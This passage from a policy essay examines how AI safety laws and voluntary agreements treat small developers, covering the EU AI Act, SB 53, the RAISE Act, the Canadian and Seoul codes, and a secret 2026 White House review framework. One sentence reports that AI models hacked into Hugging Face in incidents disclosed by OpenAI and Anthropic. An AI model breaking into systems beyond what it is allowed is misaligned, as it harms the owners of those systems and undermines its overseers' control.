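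Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the mix of state laws will continue.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers far more small developers than any of the American laws. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, a thousandth of California's threshold, and can generate language, images or video.

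Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the Act does not give them a general exemption.

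The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt at this level. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has many business users.

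A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, though Meta refused to sign it. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code with input from more than a thousand participants, including small companies. This was a much wider group than the White House had consulted.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

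These rules probably did not come from the White House commitments. The European Parliament adopted a position on regulating foundation models in June 2023, a month before the White House published the commitments.

### Where each promise went

Red-teaming is the easiest commitment to trace through later policy and legislation. The White House connected the commitments to Biden's order, and SB 1047 borrowed from the order. The connection to SB 53 is weaker because SB 53 does not require any particular test. It requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and whether it uses outside testers, and then to do what it said. The EU's testing duty resembles the first commitment, but no document connects them.

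Biden's order asked companies to disclose their protections for model weights, and SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The White House commitments also covered only "unreleased" weights. The shared wording could be a coincidence, but SB 53, like the commitments, leaves developers of open models free to publish their weights. The EU's security duty for the most powerful models only resembles the White House commitment.

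The commitments asked companies only to join a forum where they could share information, so they were not the source of mandatory incident reporting. California took that idea from the experts' report, according to the Assembly committee. The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's original RAISE Act was stricter than anything the signatories had promised.

Public reporting became law in a form that the leading firms can easily follow, since SB 53 accepts the system cards they were already publishing with new models. For a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the law requires less than the White House asked for, because the seven basic facts do not include safety evaluations or effects on bias. The only documented link between this requirement and the White House commitments is Wiener's general statement about codifying commitments.

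Legislators defined the scope of these laws by fixed amounts of computing instead of copying either version of the scope clause. The September 2023 version would have been worse for startups.

### A startup with 40 employees

The thresholds are as follows:

| Instrument | Main threshold | Relief for small firms or open models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 10²³ for mainly biological data | None beyond the threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
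| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Much lighter duties at or below $500 million in revenue; no open-model exemption | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Lighter duties at or below $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
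| EU, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations | Open models skip two of the four main duties | In force |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | No open-model exemption | In force |

Suppose a startup has 40 employees, $20 million in annual revenue and a language model trained with 10²⁴ operations. It has no obligations under SB 53 and will have none under the RAISE Act, because its model used a hundredth of the computing at which those laws begin to apply. SB 1047 would not have applied either. Biden's order would have applied only if the startup had trained its model mainly on biological data, because the threshold for such models was a tenth of the computing it used.

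The EU's rules do bind the startup if it offers the model in the EU. It must prepare documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. An American startup would also need a representative in the EU. If the startup publishes the weights under an open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. It does not have to red-team the model, secure its weights or report incidents, because training the model took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

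Even these duties are worth taking seriously because of the maximum fine, which the Act sets for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For this startup, 3% is only $600,000, so the limit would be €15 million, most of a year's revenue. Regulators have to consider proportionality, and a fine that large for incomplete paperwork seems unlikely.

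This result counts against the prediction that a pledge written with large firms would become the rule for everyone. The only law that binds the startup is the one least connected to the pledge, and the startup's duties under it mostly concern documentation and copyright.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content are an exception because they can bind small developers. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect in August 2026, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A small company can have that many users, and Midjourney attracted far more with a few dozen employees. The act requires these companies to embed hidden markers in images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool for detecting their own content. These requirements closely resemble the fifth commitment, although there is no documented link between them. The EU's AI Act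 goes further and requires providers of any size to mark synthetic content, including text, though the EU has been revising parts of the timetable.

### Will the thresholds keep protecting small developers?

A startup can cross a fixed threshold only if operations get cheaper or its budget grows. Critics are partly right that the threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but they confuse cheaper operations with better training methods. Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a startup can build a stronger model while staying below the threshold. That may be a problem for safety, but it adds nothing to the startup's legal duties.

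Suppose the price of a computing operation halves every two years and the startup's training budget stays the same. Its models would reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about seven years and the American 10²⁶ threshold in about thirteen. If the startup also doubled its budget every year, its models would reach them in a little over two years and about four and a half years. A fast-growing startup should therefore expect the EU's stricter duties first. In California and New York, it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million, 25 times its current revenue.

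Legislators could also change the thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, after consulting groups that include the open-source community. It could suggest a higher threshold, since the Assembly committee observed in 2024 that 10²⁶ might look trivial once models a thousand times larger existed. But the Legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The protection for small developers rests on a judgement about present risks, and a serious incident involving a small company's model could quickly reverse it.

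Fine-tuning is a weaker objection. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original model together with that used for any later changes, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model. On the most natural reading, a startup does not become a frontier developer by making small changes to someone else's huge model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original computing. At the rates above, that would cost roughly $46 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but less than $50,000 for one trained with just over 10²³. A startup could therefore easily become the provider of a modified small model, though its duties would cover only the modification.

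Indirect effects on smaller developers are the hardest to rule out. A large developer might write its own legal duties into contracts with suppliers, or a corporate customer might demand that every company selling it a model provide the documents SB 53 requires of Google. The EU's rules also help startups by entitling them to information about the models they build on.

The public record on SB 53 offers little support for this fear. Two AI startups, Elicit and Scorecard, registered their support, while the registered opponents were all business associations. But startups that the law exempts had little reason to object, and the Assembly committee compiled its list of supporters and opponents before any customer or supplier could pass the rules on.

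## How did other voluntary AI agreements treat smaller developers?

Governments kept making voluntary agreements with AI companies while legislators worked on these laws. Canada launched a code of conduct two weeks after the second round of White House commitments. Britain and South Korea announced another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Trump administration completed its framework for reviewing new models in August 2026.

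| | White House, 2023 | Canada, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | United States, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participants | Seven leading firms | Canadian firms of many sizes | Sixteen firms from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Leading firms and some unnamed smaller ones |
| Later participants | Nine | Dozens | Four | Unknown |
| Text | Public | Public | Public | Unpublished |
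| Models covered | New models above a set level of ability | General-purpose generative systems of any ability | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks, according to unnamed sources |
| Open-weight models | Companies may publish weights | No separate rule | No exemption | Exempt in early August; unclear since |
| Main objection | Leading firms settled the terms in private | Canada needs builders, not referees | Companies set their own risk limits | Secrecy favours the largest laboratories |

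### Canada's developers and managers

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, launched the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* for advanced generative AI systems on 27 September 2023. It was also a stopgap, meant to apply until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died in January 2025, but the code remained in place.

The Canadian government divided the duties by what a company does. Developers choose the training data, then build and test the model. They should check the data for bias and red-team the model. Managers put a system into operation, control access to it and monitor its use. They should watch for harmful uses and make clear that a system is AI if people could mistake it for a human. Companies have extra duties for systems that are open to the public.

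The Canadian code assigns duties according to a company's role. The White House text mentioned roles but attached no duties to them, so the Canadian code is an improvement for a startup that builds a chatbot on another company's model. Such a startup is a manager and has no duty to examine training data it has never seen. But a startup that trains and runs its own model has the duties of both roles. The code has no exemption for small companies, only a provision that risk management be proportionate to the risks of a company's activities.

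The code has no capability threshold either, so it covers much weaker models than the July 2023 commitments did. It also has no separate rule for open weights. Anyone who downloads and runs an open model controls its operation, so on the most natural reading that person becomes the manager. This division of work is sensible, but it relies on people who have probably never heard of the code.

Canadian officials consulted on an outline of their voluntary code for generative AI in August 2023. The first signatories included BlackBerry, the telecoms company Telus, and the startups Ada and Cohere. More companies joined that December, including AltaML, BlueDot and kama.ai, all far smaller than Google.

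The best-known objection to the code came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, then one of Canada's most valuable companies. "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders," he wrote on social media, adding that other countries could regulate while Canada invited people to come and build. Lütke objected to regulation in general and did not argue, as critics in Washington had about the White House commitments, that the code favoured large firms. Many startup founders would agree with both arguments.

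### Seoul and the spread of the White House list

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024 had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were Mistral, a French startup then about a year old; Naver and Samsung, from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi; Zhipu, from Beijing; and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia and the startups 01.AI, Magic and MiniMax joined later.

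The Seoul text opens with a list of good practices for frontier developers that covers all eight White House commitments in nearly the same order. Some of the wording is identical, including the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Mistral and Naver endorsed these terms as normal practice ten months after seven American companies had agreed to them. Their endorsement is better evidence than anything in the American laws that the commitments could "set the tone" for companies that had no part in writing them, as Morrison Foerster had predicted, although Mistral and Naver did choose to sign.

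The Seoul commitments also went further than the White House's. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Before the next summit, in February 2025, it also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders might have no model in scope but still have to publish a framework.

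This gives a rough test of whether small companies could manage that work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Mistral was not one of them, and neither was IBM, which could certainly have afforded to produce one. Magic was on the list with only a few dozen employees, but it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, so its example is weak evidence about startups without rich investors.

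The Seoul commitments did not exempt open-weight developers. The promise to keep risks below a limit is stricter for them in practice, because they cannot fix a model after its release. Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute signed anyway. Critics at the time mostly said the terms were too weak. Fran Bennett, then interim head of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what was dangerous.

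### Trump's order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began looking for a way to examine such models before their release. An early draft of the executive order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June set a limit of 30 days.

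In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would receive the model before everyone else.

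Under the order, the government can get a model up to 30 days before the company releases it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If the partners then had the model to themselves for 13 days, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, the public would get it up to 43 days after the government. Most press accounts of the finished framework describe a review of up to 30 days before release, without specifying whether that means release to partners or to the public, so the total wait is uncertain.

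### Who was at the White House on 4 August?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). All three had attended the May 2023 meeting that began the talks on the commitments. An official told Axios that the administration was now engaging with "many more" companies, and on 4 August the administration invited some of them to review the resulting framework.

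Reports of that meeting disagree about who attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, cited unnamed sources who listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, a source told Nolan, at the same magazine, that only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, put the number at more than ten. In September, Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

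These accounts may contradict each other less than they appear to, because there seems to have been more than one session that day, and a company worth a billion dollars is small compared with Microsoft. If Forlini's sources were right, "excluded" is probably too strong for smaller companies as a group. But none of these reports names a smaller company that attended, and every company they name had signed the 2023 commitments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that firms without an invitation remained "in the dark" about the contents.

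### What is known about the terms

Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the meetings:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
- During the review, the developer's own employees have limited access to the model, which sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
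- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous sources of its own for the focus on top American models and the exemption for open ones. The agreement between the two outlets is reassuring, but it may not be independent confirmation because the same few people could have spoken to both. It is also unclear how final the terms were, since the White House called the framework complete while people at the meeting discussed holding another one.

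According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The July 2023 scope clause was also ambiguous, but it named five models for comparison. The framework's deciding threshold is classified, whereas a developer can work out for itself whether it has passed California's computing threshold.

Most startups are so far behind the leaders that this hardly matters, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. It is less clear whether the framework would cover a small company that specialises in finding software flaws. Its model might be mediocre at everything else but among the best at hacking, which the NSA is supposed to measure. If the model were covered, the review conditions would be a heavy burden, because a ten-person company may have only one model to work on, while a large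 laboratory can move its staff to another project for a month.

### Does the open-weight exemption help open developers?

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once a developer has released them. This appears to help open developers, who avoid the wait, the secure storage and the limits on their own staff. It also appears to leave fewer obstacles for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

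Chan also pointed out that many of the best open models are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with the American government. Chinese models would have to be dealt with by other measures, such as limits on their use in the United States.

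The exemption may harm the developers it spares. Nolan reported that some people expected it to push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

This requires customers to know which models the government has reviewed. The administration has published no list, but developers can advertise a review themselves. OpenAI mentioned its work with the government when it announced GPT-5.6, and the press then reported that the administration had given the model a "green light". A cautious bank could easily take that as an endorsement. It could also conclude that a model needing a month of scrutiny by intelligence officials must be dangerous, and prefer one that didn't need it. None of the August and September reports describes a customer who switched for either reason, so this remains a prediction. It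 is weaker than the first reading, which rests on burdens that open developers definitely avoid.

Under either reading, the remedy is to let open developers volunteer for review on published terms. That might already be happening. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the framework. Two people at the 4 August meeting had already told reporters that the government would leave open models out only "for now", according to Gao. Since the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House made the change.

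### Thierer's charge of licensing

Adam Thierer, who had opposed AI licensing since 2023, told Nolan that the Trump administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Trump ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, so Thierer's charge depends on how officials have behaved.

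The evidence for it comes mostly from June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the export controls as an implicit threat behind OpenAI's limited release. The think tank is left-leaning, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) drew the same conclusion in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security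 risk.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. This is a good answer to the fear of a formal licensing system, but a weaker one to Thierer, because a court can only stop a demand that somebody challenges, and OpenAI complied. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The danger was real, since in July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents.

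If this is licensing, it has so far fallen on the richest developers. Anthropic lost sales of its best models and OpenAI had to delay a launch, while startups released models freely. Smaller developers feared in 2023 that only the leading companies would be able to get a licence, but in the summer of 2026 it looked more as if only those companies needed one. Smaller developers could come to need one too if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models improve, or if large customers begin to demand a government review from every supplier.

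### Why keep the framework secret?

The administration has given little public explanation. The order classifies the tests, which makes sense because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and show foreign governments what American agencies look for. But the order does not classify the framework itself. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that just because something was unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This reply describes the policy but does little to explain it. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment, or something else.

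On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking that the framework be published. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity on the right, and included Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute. They accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of it, but argued that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" could distort the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

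The letter makes almost the same case that critics made against the 2023 commitments, but the facts now support it better, because in 2023 a startup could at least read what Google had promised. It has the same weakness as the earlier complaints, though, because it gives no example of a developer that secrecy has harmed. The signatories were advocacy groups, think tanks and consumer organisations speaking on behalf of smaller laboratories, and no AI developer signed it.

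Others have tried to obtain the text through the courts and Congress. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text and the names of the participants from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It had received no documents when it sued on 1 September, according to its complaint and its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Five Democratic senators had asked for the testing standards before the August meeting. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over, and told Fortune that AI oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

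The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who has access to it. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

### What the design choices mean for a startup

Publishing the terms of the 2023 commitments limited the damage that a private negotiation could do, though it did not make the commitments fair. A startup that had not signed could compare itself with the text, tell a customer that it met the same standard, or argue in public that a clause was unworkable. Canadian startups and the later Seoul signatories could read the terms before deciding whether to join. A company outside the 2026 talks can do none of this. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that such secrecy favors incumbents.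 A laboratory that knows the terms can plan its launch around a review, while one that doesn't may learn about them a month before it hoped to start selling.

The administration could fix most of this by publishing who may apply, what a company has to hand over, how long each stage lasts and how officials protect trade secrets. It could still keep the hacking tests classified.

Participants also gain more than they did in 2023. The White House signatories got publicity and a set of duties. Under the June order, a participating developer also helps the government select the trusted partners that receive a model early. Suppose two companies sell software that uses the same laboratory's models to find security flaws, and only the larger company is a trusted partner. If it receives a new model 13 days early, it can use that time to check its customers' systems before its competitor has access.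 The smaller company may never find out why it wasn't chosen. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Canadian and Seoul texts gave their signatories a comparable say over other companies' access.

Leaving an agreement open to new signatories helps only if companies can find out how to join. The White House never explained how to sign the 2023 commitments, though nine more companies eventually did. The 2026 order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, which is useful in principle. In early August, however, the White House had reportedly not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with companies, so a startup whose model had worrying hacking abilities would not have known whom to ask.
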